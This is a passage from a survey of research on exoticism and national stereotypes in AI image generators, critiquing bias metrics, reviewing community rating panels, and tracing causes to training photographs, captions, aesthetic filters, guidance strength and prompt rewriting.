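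A model can also vary its pictures too much, so more varied pictures of a culture are not necessarily more accurate. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared generated pictures of cars in Indonesia with real photographs. The photographs, which mostly showed ordinary mid-range cars, had a diversity score of 0.49, while Stable Diffusion 2's pictures scored 0.85. In *CuRe* (2025), automatic diversity scores tended to correlate negatively with people's judgements of the pictures.

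### Whose idea of suitable clothes?

The auditors read a low similarity score as a sign of "activity-appropriate" dress. Their examples are polo shirts for golf, formal wear at the office, trekking poles on a hike, and white tennis clothes like those Wimbledon requires.

Some of the signs used to score an image as exotic or ordinary reflect the customs of one part of the world. The white clothing required at Wimbledon, for example, is a traditional English costume. A Sudanese man in a white robe at his desk may be wearing what he wears there every day, but putting him in a grey suit would improve the image's score by making him look more British. Auditors who reward that change encourage developers to replace one narrow picture of Sudanese men with another.

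Alsudais used a better standard, recording separately whether the clothes looked traditional and whether they would be impractical for football or jogging. A business suit is impractical for jogging, but a headscarf isn't necessarily. This standard also depends somewhat on culture, since people jog in all sorts of clothes, but it is based on function rather than fashion. It works only for activities that require suitable clothing. Nobody needs a particular outfit to drink coffee, so the only fair comparison for a café scene is with what people in that country wear to cafés. A traditional robe in a Riyadh café would be weak evidence of stereotyping.

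Software that scores pictures can share the bias being tested. Alsudais used CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN and the language model GPT-4.1 mini to score how well each picture matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, though no prompt had asked for it. For joggers, CLIP's average score was 34.08 with traditional dress and 32.70 without. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini no longer gave pictures with traditional dress higher scores, so the name seems to have caused the difference. A developer who used such scores to select the best pictures could make a model's output more exotic while believing that it was becoming more accurate.

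The safest method is to have people count named features by rules they wrote in advance, and to use similarity scores to find sets of pictures to examine more closely. Software can help if it scores different aspects separately. *GeoDiv* does this for affluence, upkeep, background and the variety of objects, so a change in background can't be mistaken for a change in clothing.

### An index with a flag in it

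*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) tests whether image generators show Western countries through political and modern symbols and other countries through cultural and traditional ones. It covers 12 countries, 11 subjects such as women, students, festivals and cities, and three models (GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Nano Banana), with one image for each combination, or 396 in total. The prompts had the form "women in China" and specified no activity, so the study measures default depictions, not whether they persist when a prompt specifies an activity.

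Four AI models coded every picture, and two human experts checked 67 of them. The coders counted political symbols and cultural symbols, rated the prominence of any national flag from 0 to 4, recorded whether the picture contained a sign of state sovereignty (0 or 1), and rated modernity from 1 to 5. A simple Symbolization Index sets the two counts against each other:

SI = (political − cultural) / (political + cultural + 1)

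Zhao and Liu preferred a weighted version. The Political Sovereignty Index (PSI) and the Cultural Exoticization Index (CEI) are:

PSI = 0.4 × (flag / 4) + 0.3 × sovereignty + 0.3 × (political / highest political count)

CEI = 0.4 × (cultural / highest cultural count) + 0.3 × (1 − modernity / 5) + 0.3 × (1 − flag / 4)

The Visual Orientalism Index (VOI) is PSI minus CEI. A positive score means political symbols dominate, and a negative score means the country looks exotic.

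The flag rating affects both the PSI and the CEI. A picture of a cook in jeans in a modern kitchen in Cairo, with no symbols of any kind, would have a PSI of 0. Its CEI would be 0.30, entirely because there is no flag, so its VOI would be −0.30. Adding a huge Egyptian flag behind the cook, with nothing else changed, would raise the flag rating from 0 to 4. This would add 0.40 to the PSI and remove 0.30 from the CEI, raising the VOI by 0.70, to +0.40.

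Under the study's own coding rules, the rise is even larger, because a flag also counts as a sign of sovereignty, which adds another 0.30, and as a political symbol, which adds a little more. The total rise is over 1.00 on an index that runs from −1 to +1, though the cook is no less exotic than before. A man in a pharaoh's headcloth waving a big flag would score well above zero, while the ordinary cook without a flag scores worse than the average picture of Australia.

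| Country | VOI | Cultural symbols per image | Flag prominence (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.170 | 1.92 | 2.13 |
| United Kingdom | +0.024 | 3.17 | 1.84 |
| Australia | −0.241 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Brazil | −0.378 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| France | −0.437 | 3.73 | 0.32 |
| South Korea | −0.484 | 3.43 | 0.16 |
| Germany | −0.488 | 3.55 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.580 | 4.54 | 0.02 |
| Egypt | −0.637 | 4.67 | 0.00 |

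The averages for the United States and Egypt differ by 0.807. The two flag terms account for 0.373 of that gap, and the other political terms for 0.229. Only about 0.205, a quarter of the gap, comes from cultural symbols and a traditional appearance, the parts related to exoticism. Americans often display their flag, so some of the difference may be accurate.

Zhao and Liu found that France and Germany scored like South Korea, while the United States and Britain scored highest. They concluded that "English-language centrism" had replaced the old divide between West and East. But they grouped the United States with Britain only after seeing these scores. A test of whether the top two countries score higher than the other ten is bound to look impressive, and the probability it produces can't be interpreted in the usual way. Australia is also English-speaking but doesn't fit the pattern. They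 attributed this to its being geographically peripheral, an explanation they also made after seeing the result.

The coding rules also contribute to this result. They list Big Ben and the Statue of Liberty as political symbols, but the Eiffel Tower and Cologne Cathedral as cultural ones. An image of Big Ben therefore raises Britain's score, while an image of the Eiffel Tower lowers France's. On the plain count of cultural symbols, the supposed English-speaking pair is no longer grouped together, because Britain is slightly above Brazil and the United States is next to Australia.

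Some of the statistics are also wrong. Zhao and Liu compared five Western countries with seven others and reported p-values of 0.018 for the CEI and 0.023 for the VOI. With twelve countries, their t-values of −2.05 and 2.18 correspond to p-values of about 0.07 and 0.054, neither of which meets the usual threshold of 0.05. In their tests on festivals, they counted 60 Western images and 84 others, but the design produced only 15 and 21. Both counts are exactly four times too large, and there were four AI coders, so Zhao and Liu seem to have counted each coder's verdict as a separate image. That would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

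The most reliable result is the simple count of cultural symbols. Pictures of the seven non-Western countries contained 4.02 on average, against 2.87 for the five Western ones, and the reported p-value of 0.020 matches its t-value. The contrast between subjects also merits follow-up. Festivals showed the widest gap between the two groups on the VOI, at 0.711, whereas cities showed almost none, at 0.015. Because the study used only one image for each combination of country, subject and model, it can support statements about averages but hardly any about specific combinations, such as how Midjourney depicts Egyptian festivals.

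### The models of 2026

Newer models follow prompts much better than the ones in most of these audits, so a user who asks for a baseball cap should be more likely to get one. This may not help with "a person from Egypt jogging", because the prompt doesn't specify clothes and a jogger in a robe still matches it. Exotic imagery could therefore stop overriding explicit requests but remain the default and persist across activities.

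Alsudais offers the most direct comparison of an older and a newer model. Traditional dress appeared in 31.1 per cent of DALL-E 3's pictures and 25.7 per cent of those from Nano Banana Pro, which Google released about two years later, a modest improvement. But the share of football and jogging pictures showing impractical clothing rose from 13.6 to 18.2 per cent. By a standard test, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign of a fall.

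The association between traditional dress and world region also rose, from 0.37 in DALL-E 3 to 0.50 in Nano Banana Pro. When Alsudais asked the newer model for couples cooking at home, 19 of the 21 pictures for the Middle East and North Africa showed traditional clothes. Some of those clothes may be normal to wear at home, and there was only one picture per country. Even so, the result suggests that the newer model still dresses people by nationality.

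Dai and colleagues tested later models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, on prompts that didn't specify the stereotyped attribute. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 per cent of its pictures, the best result of the four models, but it also had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49 out of 5. Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt in only 78 per cent of its pictures and scored 3.22. These results suggest that a model can follow prompts more accurately without having less stereotyped defaults.

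This is only indirect evidence about exoticism. Dai and colleagues chose prompts that had produced stereotypes in Qwen-Image, so the scores can't show how often GPT Image 2 stereotypes people in ordinary use. The stereotypes came from two existing collections of sentences and mostly concern occupation, race and gender. Only 35 of the 1,831 sets were about nationality, and the software judges could rarely identify the nationality shown in a picture. The researchers also tested the explicit requests only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, so their results don't show whether GPT Image 2 would draw the woman mover.

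A weak model can look fairer than it is. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, two older models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, had bias scores close to zero, largely because they were bad at following the instructions. If newer models appear to stereotype more, part of the increase may come from their drawing scenes that the older ones could not.

Other faults have changed form. In *GeoDiv*, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew houses that looked poor and badly kept, with an affluence score of 1.74 out of 5. FLUX.1 drew houses that scored 4.15 for affluence and 4.99 for upkeep, but they all looked much alike and did not closely resemble houses in the countries named. This is an improvement for critics of poverty images but little progress on flattening. Urman and colleagues still found flattening in the words that GPT-Image-1.5, a commercial system, adds to prompts.

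*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), the widest recent audit, did not examine exoticism, but researchers could code its pictures for headgear and costume. It covers 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Each system was asked for men and women in eight occupations, using 14 terms that include Nigerian, Indian, Mexican, German and American, with five images per combination. That makes 80 pictures of Indians per system, from doctors to construction workers, with Germans as a non-English-speaking Western comparison. The prompts asked for a fully visible face, so many of the pictures may cut off the clothes, and no occupation was also tested with a request for a different outfit.

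None of these audits includes 25 pictures each of an Egyptian cooking, an Egyptian jogging and an Egyptian wearing a baseball cap, made with a generator released in the second half of 2026. Anyone with an account could make them in an afternoon, along with the same pictures of a Latvian for comparison.

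## Asking the people who are depicted

Anyone can count how many AI-generated images of Egyptian joggers show them in robes, but it takes a panel of people who know Egypt to judge whether Egyptians still dress that way, whether the robe belongs to another region, and whether anyone in Egypt would mind the depiction.

### What a score leaves out

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) measured how closely automatic scores follow human judgement. Four image generators produced 3,637 pictures of family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals in ten countries, and three people rated each picture. The raters had grown up in the country they judged, and all except some of those judging China still lived there.

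The best automatic score had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38, so software does badly partly because people disagree. The gap between software and people was wider for the reasons behind the scores. One scoring system also generates explanations for its scores, and these were rated only 2.19 out of 5 for how well they matched the raters' complaints.

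Those complaints differed by country. In Canada and Poland, about two-thirds concerned something in the prompt that was missing from the picture. In Japan and Iran, most concerned things that weren't in the prompt, such as a missing ritual or the wrong dress, and software can't find these by checking a picture against its prompt. An overall mark is also a poor guide to stereotyping, because raters often gave stereotyped pictures good marks, and the correlation between the marks and the stereotype flags was only −0.21.

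For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in Pakistan, India and Sri Lanka how they judged pictures of their own cultures, and sorted the answers into five kinds.

| Kind of judgement | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The generated Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest building, did not look like the real one |
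| Missingness | Scenes of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Long dresses and hijabs looked Arab to a Pakistani participant |
| Coherence | Women at a Pakistani press club, where women go to protest, wore jewellery as if for a picnic |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which recalled a Western stereotype |

Software could check the tower against photographs. The other judgements depend on knowing how people live, and the one about beards also depends on guessing what foreigners think.

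That guess matters for exoticism, which concerns how a picture looks to an outsider. If a picture shows an Egyptian cooking in a pharaoh's headcloth, Egyptians can confirm that nobody dresses that way to cook, but outsiders would be better placed to say whether the cook looks picturesque to them. The studies below asked only the people depicted. Many of them had good grounds for their guesses. For example, people abroad often ask one Indian participant in *AI's Regimes of Representation* whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*.

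### Two panels on older generators

The panels that brought exoticism into AI research judged models that developers have long since replaced. Their findings can guide what researchers look for in the generators of late 2026, but they are not evidence of how those generators behave.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, the researchers recruited participants through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts. Of the 219 people who replied, 36 took part: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and 8 for Bangladesh. Each attended two 90-minute group sessions on one country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers worked into a set of 120. Three weeks later, they looked at four pictures per prompt, two from each of two generators, and commented on their strengths and weaknesses.

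The researchers grouped the complaints into three failures:

- The generators failed to recognise cultural subjects. They could imitate Monet but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain, and they turned Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, into a lone man dressed like a king.
- They fell back on dominant cultures. A prompt for the Bangladesh Liberation War gave men in turbans, who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers.
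- They repeated familiar tropes, which showed South Asia as poor, South Asia as exotic, Dalits as powerless, and Muslims as people who do nothing but worship.

The evidence for the exotic trope is fairly weak. Participants mentioned snake charmers, cows in the street and tribal women in heavy silver jewellery, but mostly as examples from other media. Their main complaint about the generated pictures was about colour, in response to a prompt for a painting of "Queer South Asia" with symbols of South Asia and of queer culture. Such a prompt would probably give bright colours for any region, since some of the symbols would presumably be rainbows. The prompt less easily explains a Pakistani participant's comment. She or he thought the ill-defined dark bodies looked uncannily like those in early photographs, when photographers set light and processing to suit white skin.

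Ghosh and colleagues tested persistence more directly by generating the images in front of their participants and letting them try follow-up prompts. They recruited the 25 Indian participants through their social networks and notices in public places, then assigned them to groups at random so that people from one region would not all be together. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated four images for each prompt.

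In images generated of a middle-class Indian family, every woman wore a saree, though many of the men wore Western clothes. The participants then tried other prompts to get rid of the saree. "Indian people in Western attire" still produced mostly sarees on the women, "Indian people in Suits" produced almost only men, and "Indian women in Suits" produced sarees again. In India, a woman's "suit" can also mean a tunic with loose trousers, but the images didn't match that meaning either.

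Participants found the stalls in the market pictures mostly plausible but too colorful, objecting to the splashes of pink, orange and neon blue. One had seen markets decorated in the evening, "but not as colorful as these images are". Photographs of real markets would have been a useful check on the participants' memories.

Ghosh and colleagues reported mixed-up regional details as a separate harm, which they called cultural misappropriation. A single plate of "Indian breakfast" combined dishes from several regions. Women wore southern Kanjivaram sarees in a northern style. Dancers held the poses of Odissi, a classical dance of eastern India, but wore ornaments above the forehead, whereas Odissi headgear sits near the back of the head. "Misappropriation" is an odd name for this, since it usually means that one group has taken something from another. But it makes sense to separate it from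 exoticism. A viewer who doesn't know Odissi wouldn't notice the misplaced headgear, so the mistake can't be what makes the dancer look exotic to them.

### Eight countries and one generator

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, involved 59 people from 19 countries and used Google's Gemini, a newer system than those in the two older studies. They had planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural features, but gave this up after workshop participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test.

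Team members from eight countries each generated 39 images of their own country, three for each of 13 prompts on subjects such as breakfasts and birthday parties. They wrote down beforehand what an image should and should not include. They and two or three other people from the same country then rated the images, and each group met to discuss them.

The raters found stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group called every picture stereotyped, which fits the earlier finding that prompt revision flattened Switzerland severely. They called none demeaning, and recognised the idealised Switzerland that their own country advertises to tourists. People can therefore see that a model has reduced their country to a few features without feeling insulted. The Ugandans found 60 per cent demeaning, largely because the pictures showed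 poor, rural places even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and they expected the pictures to keep tourists away.

Participants in the Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Kazakh and Ugandan groups repeatedly said that the clothes came from their culture but were too patterned or elaborate for ordinary life. This is the closest the study comes to confirming exoticism in a newer model's images. But Irish participants similarly complained that Gemini filled Irish birthday parties with shamrocks and leprechaun hats.

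The percentages come from very small panels. Only 16 people from outside the team rated pictures, and 13 of them were women. The team recruited them through convenience sampling, which means choosing whoever is easy to reach.

### Where insiders disagree

In one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops, Gemini generated images of children using technology, then African children, then children in a Congolese village. The African children mostly appeared in school, in orderly rows. A participant from Lebanon said that such output mirrors existing realities, and one from South Africa thought the village picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. A participant from Britain objected that the children looked regimented, as they do in charity appeals. All three views are reasonable, but the study lists none of the speakers as Congolese.

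The participants in the 2024 groups who accepted village women as India's default had a statistical basis for their view. Because 65 per cent of Indians live in the countryside, a perfectly representative model would show village women in all four images of a set about 18 per cent of the time (0.65⁴).

The sharpest argument was about pictures of women in traditional clothes, at the 2025 workshops that Qadri and colleagues ran in Pakistan. One participant said that a picture should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. She said she didn't expect to see a crop top in a bazaar, "even though that is very me". Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from modern society. They disagreed about the purpose of a picture of Pakistan, though they agreed about what women wear. Participants in the same workshop also debated whether street scenes should be spotless.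 One said that ambassadors would want them whitewashed, but that the group wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in.

Even people who dislike the same picture may want opposite replacements. In the 2023 study, the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced an image of a dusty street with a few rickshaws. One Pakistani participant felt it lacked the city's old frescoes and woodwork. Another complained that pictures of Pakistani cities showed only old-fashioned open markets, not upscale modern ones. Adding frescoes would please the first participant but make the picture look more like a travel brochure.

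Many objections had little to do with the West. Participants in the 2023 study said that the images of "Indian food" showed North Indian food, that the houses of worship were overwhelmingly Hindu, and that the dances were those of the upper castes. In the 2024 groups, southerners found no dosas in the breakfast images and none of their own customs in the wedding images. About 80 per cent of Indians are Hindu, so a Hindu majority in the pictures is accurate, but only about 28 per cent live in the north. A panel of upper-caste Hindus in Delhi might well have approved all of these pictures.

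Power differences within a country can also make an attempt at diversity have the opposite effect. A Kashmiri participant in 2025 said that adding women in hijabs might count as diversity in the West, but that Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs, and women who were not Muslim.

### How a panel can mislead

Who takes part in these studies affects what they find. *AI's Regimes of Representation* required participants to speak English, and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so the panel probably leaned towards the urban upper class, as the paper acknowledges. The panel of Ghosh and colleagues had no Muslims and only one person from north-east India. The complaint that "Festivals of India" left out Muslim festivals therefore came from non-Muslims, who were right about the omission but couldn't say how Muslims would want to appear.

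Newer studies aren't necessarily broader. *Jury Duty* (2026) used pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ten raters aged 24 to 30, recruited through university-affiliated social media groups. The researchers kept the age range narrow because generations differ in their cultural reference points, but a panel this young can't show whether a picture looks dated to a 60-year-old.

People who have moved abroad judge images of their country differently from those who stayed. Irish participants living abroad minded the constant pints of Guinness more than residents did, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as foreigners. Emigrants know how outsiders see their country, which is relevant to exoticism, but they may not know what people at home wear now. *SeeGULL* (2023), a collection of written stereotypes, handled this by recruiting separate groups of people who live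 in a region and people in the United States who identify with it.

Both older studies showed four pictures per prompt, too few to establish that a feature appears even half the time. In the 2023 study, the four came from two different models, so they are even weaker evidence about either model.

How researchers ask the question may matter more than the number of pictures. Nayak and colleagues' raters flagged only 10 to 16 per cent of pictures as stereotyped, depending on the model, whereas Kiden and colleagues report nearly 75 per cent. The studies differed in countries, prompts, models and procedure. Nayak and colleagues showed one picture per model for each prompt, which they acknowledge makes patterns hard to see. Kiden and colleagues showed three, to people who had just written down what a picture should avoid and would therefore tend to find those faults. Neither team included real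 photographs, so we don't know how many of them the same raters would have called stereotyped.

People from a culture can also ask for stereotypes of it. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that raters in every location often relied on common stereotypes when they judged whether a picture represented a region. In the 2025 workshops, a Sri Lankan participant wanted pictures of the country to include its national trees, bird and animals. A model that put them in every picture would satisfy that participant but reduce Sri Lanka to a few symbols.

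### Composing a panel

Several of these problems are cheap to avoid:

- Recruit through local partners and hold the discussion in the language that participants use at home. In 2025, Qadri and colleagues let partners in each country advise on which social divisions mattered there.
- Include the groups that the prompts name and those that the default depictions leave out, with at least two people from each so that nobody has to speak for a whole group. In 2023, a Dalit academic described the clichés about Dalit life in detail, while participants from other castes did not.
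- Stop dividing when a further division is unlikely to change the judgement. No panel can include every kind of Indian.
- Record age, sex, region, religion and country of residence, and any connection with the researchers. In the South Korean group of Kiden and colleagues, the only person who found the double eyelids in the pictures demeaning was a member of the research team.
- Show about 25 pictures per prompt, with unlabelled real photographs among them.
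- Ask separately whether the picture is accurate, dated, from the wrong region or insulting, and ask what it gets right.
- Collect private ratings before any discussion, so that confident speakers don't settle the matter for everyone.

Some researchers give one person the authority to judge for a community. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leads chosen by three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States consulted members about how they wanted to appear, then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers trained software on each lead's ratings. On new pictures, the software's scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 to 0.50 with the lead's ratings, compared with at most 0.13 for a standard score based on CLIP.

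This works for an organisation whose members have agreed on what they want. Egypt has no equivalent. The nearest might be the tourism ministry, which has its own reasons to favour pictures of pyramids. Even a single judge is not perfectly consistent. When one of the Kenyan leads rated pictures a second time, agreement with the first ratings was 0.54 on a version of kappa.

### Reporting a split verdict

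High agreement can be a sign of a narrow panel. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The Pakistani group averaged 0.53 and the Irish group 0.42, and each consisted of women of similar age. The South Koreans averaged 0.01 and the Nigerians −0.06. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one Nigerian picture demeaning, but neither of the men did. An average would hide who disagreed, which readers need to know.

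Majority voting is also the wrong way to settle questions of fact. Gemini generated a picture of a Swiss person in Bavarian lederhosen, and two French-speaking Swiss raters found it coherent. Only the group's one German-speaking Swiss rater recognised the mistake, so a majority vote would have accepted the costume as Swiss. When one panellist says that a garment comes from somewhere else, the researchers should look it up. They should also use surveys or photographs to check how common something is, because insiders know only part of their own country. Participants in Pakistan learned from one another that people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz, the spring new year, with egg-breaking contests, and one participant had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi.

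Nobody can look up whether a picture is insulting or what it should show, so a report should say how many people took each view, who they were and why they held it. Here is an invented example for 25 pictures of women in a Lahore bazaar, all in traditional dress.

| Question | Living in Pakistan (8 people) | Living abroad (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Could a woman in this bazaar dress like this? | 8 yes | 4 yes |
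| Should all 25 women be dressed like this? | 3 yes, 5 no | 4 no |
| Is the set insulting? | 1 yes, 7 no | 3 yes, 1 no |

A third of this panel found the pictures insulting, but reporting that "a third of Pakistanis found the pictures insulting" would mislead almost all readers. The panelists agree that the clothes are right, and most want more variety. Those who found the pictures insulting are mainly people who live among foreigners. If some panelists changed their minds after hearing the others, the report should give the numbers from before and after.

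## Finding which part of the system produces the pattern

If a panel agrees that a model puts too many Mexicans in sombreros, a developer needs to know where the sombreros come from to correct this. The model may have learned mostly from tourist photographs of Mexico, or it may have learned from varied photographs and a language model added "sombrero" to the prompt. New training photographs would help in the first case but not the second. The finished picture looks the same either way, so the developer can't identify the cause from scores computed on images alone, such as the similarity scores of Ghosh and colleagues.

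### Who took the pictures

In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) examined who takes the pictures of African countries on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that has supplied many computer-vision datasets. They searched the site for the names of 54 African countries and kept the pictures with map coordinates. They did the same for four European countries, each paired with an African country of similar population. For each of these eight countries, they drew 2,000 pictures at random and compared where each picture was taken with the home location in the photographer's profile.

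| African country | Pictures by outsiders for each local one | European country | Pictures by outsiders for each local one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 2.7 | Switzerland | 0.7 |
| Djibouti | 4.4 | Cyprus | 0.5 |
| Central African Republic | 3.7 | Finland | 0.5 |

Outsiders took about 73 per cent of the pictures in the Sierra Leone sample and 41 per cent in the Swiss one. Their shares were higher among all the pictures Naggita and colleagues had collected, where outsiders took 4.3 pictures for every one taken by a local in Sierra Leone and 1.4 in Switzerland. Outsiders therefore took most of the pictures of Switzerland too, which may be one reason chalets are so common.

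Visitors' photographs are a plausible source of exotic defaults. A visitor to Freetown is more likely to photograph a market than a tax office, and a model trained on visitors' pictures would learn that preference. But *Flickr Africa* supports this explanation less than the table suggests. Paid annotators labelled the contents of its pictures, and the African and European sets were nearly alike. About 78 per cent of the African pictures and 79 per cent of the European ones were outdoors, and 90 per cent of both showed public places. Naggita and colleagues suggest that people of similar backgrounds may be photographing both continents.

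The labels are also too coarse to settle the question, because a masked dancer and a man waiting for a bus both count as a person outdoors in a public place. A better test would code the pictures for dress, ritual and machinery, as Lutz and Collins did for *National Geographic*, and compare locals' and visitors' pictures of the same country. The profiles are only a rough guide to who is local, since a Sierra Leonean who lives in London counts as an outsider even on a visit home.

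Some countries have few pictures. Switzerland had 18 times as many mapped pictures as Sierra Leone. But a shortage of pictures can't be the main problem for Egypt, at least on Flickr, where it had 105,996 mapped pictures, close to Finland's 119,901. What Egypt's pictures show and the words that accompany them matter more. Such words can be misleading. Of the mapped pictures that a search for "Chad" returned, 5 per cent came from Chad and 55 per cent from the United States, where Chad is a man's name.

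Naggita and colleagues recommend collecting pictures locally where the web has few, but they did not test whether training a model on such pictures changes its output. Local photographers might also produce clichés. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, Swiss raters recognised the generated stereotypes from Switzerland's own publicity.

### When captions mention nationality

People mostly mention nationality in a caption when it is the point of the picture. A photograph of a woman at a bus stop in Delhi will probably have a caption about a woman or a bus, but if the same woman is wearing a bridal saree, the caption may well be "Indian bride". An image generator learns the word "Indian" from pictures whose captions contain it, and these are more likely to be pictures like the second.

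The effect can be large. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of Indian women, 400 of them in sarees, and people write "Indian" in the captions of 60 per cent of the saree pictures and 10 per cent of the others. Then 300 pictures are labelled "Indian", and 240 of them, or 80 per cent, show a saree. When asked for an Indian woman, a model that learned these captions perfectly would draw sarees twice as often as they occur in the photographs, even though every caption is true.

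There is good evidence that people write captions selectively, though it concerns race rather than dress. People describing photographs for the research collection Flickr30K wrote "asian" or "black" much more often than "white" or "caucasian". *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) extends the comparison to Dutch and German, in which describers mentioned that someone was white almost only to contrast them with another person in the picture. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) attributes a similar pattern in COCO, another standard collection, to the belief that white is the norm. Paid describers may also mention ethnicity because they have to write something and the picture offers little else.

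Captions written by software might weaken the link between nationality and costume. One captioning program never produced the word "Japanese", although people had used it 69 times in the COCO captions the program learned from. It did produce "uncooked" and "soaked", which are about as common in those captions. A developer who replaced people's captions with this program's would lose some of the skewed labels, but also the word "Japanese". Neither paper trained an image generator on altered captions, so the effect on default depictions is inferred.

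### Filtering for beauty

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how appealing a picture is. The non-profit LAION applied it to LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.86 billion pictures captioned with the descriptions that websites attach to them. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored 4.5 or more, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection. Only about 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or more. Researchers often use this top tier to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples.

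The ratings used to train the predictor came from a narrow group of people. About 60 per cent of its training pictures are entries in an English-language online photography contest, scored by the site's members. Another 34 per cent are AI-generated pictures, for which 50 volunteers supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining pictures, which LAION had collected to train the predictor on logos and lettering. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, decided by his own taste how much weight to give each source.

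Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze".

But nothing from the departments of medieval art or Greek and Roman art reached 6.5 either, and the Greek and Roman department had the lowest median score in the museum. Of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects, one reached 6.5. Much of the pattern could therefore come from the predictor scoring flat, realistic pictures of places and people higher than photographs of pots and statues. Among paintings on the website WikiArt, it gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès and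 to one of 762 by Picasso.

The captions are more relevant to exoticism than the museum is. Pictures whose captions mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to reach 6.5, and those whose captions mentioned men, Muslims or Jews were less likely to. Captions with "Asian" or "African" also did better than captions with "European", although this comparison is shaky because captions seldom mention that someone is European. The filter therefore keeps some pictures of non-Western people, but it may mainly keep those in which a photographer has made them picturesque, since much of the top tier comes from websites where photographers and artists show or sell their work.

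Taylor and colleagues did not code what the people in the pictures wore, so this last step is a guess. It would be easy to check because the predictor is public, and anyone could run it on a few hundred photographs of Cairo, half from festivals and half from offices. Showing that the filter changes what a generator draws would take more work, because someone would have to train one model with the filter and another without it. Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that allow for different tastes, but did not test any. They also note that developers now disclose much less about their training data, so it is hard to know which current generators depend on this filter.

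### Settings that favour the typical picture

Even if the training pictures and captions were fair, the settings used to generate an image could exaggerate a small difference. Many diffusion models estimate the noise in a picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

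The guidance strength is w. At w = 1, the program uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Higher values give pictures that match the prompt more clearly but vary less. In theory, guidance multiplies a picture's probability by p(prompt | picture)^(w − 1), so it favours pictures that most strongly suggest the prompt.

Suppose a model has learned that 10 per cent of pictures of Egyptians show a pharaoh's headcloth, and that a picture with the headcloth suggests "Egypt" three times as strongly as one without it. At w = 3, pictures with the headcloth gain a factor of 3², or 9, relative to the others. The ratio of pictures with it to pictures without it rises from 10 to 90 to 90 to 90, so half now show a headcloth. At w = 5 the factor is 81, and the share reaches 90 per cent. Real generators follow this formula only approximately, but the example shows how a costume that appears in a minority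 of the training pictures could become the default in the output.

The evidence that this happens with national dress is indirect. The scoring programs that Alsudais tested gave higher average scores to traditional dress and to footballers and joggers in impractical clothes. The difference was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for traditional dress on CLIP's scores. If a generator's own measure of how well an image matches its prompt is skewed in a similar way, stronger guidance would favour robes over running shorts. An auditor with an open model could test this directly by keeping the prompts and starting noise fixed, changing w, and counting the headcloths.

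### WORLDVIEW and the rewritten prompts

The evidence on prompt revision is better, because some companies let outside developers read the rewritten text. Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to study revision. They wrote 280 English prompts for everyday situations, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, religion and policing. They added a place to each one and translated it into a language used there, for 31 pairings of language and place. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. This produced 8,680 versions with a place, or 8,960 prompts including the originals.

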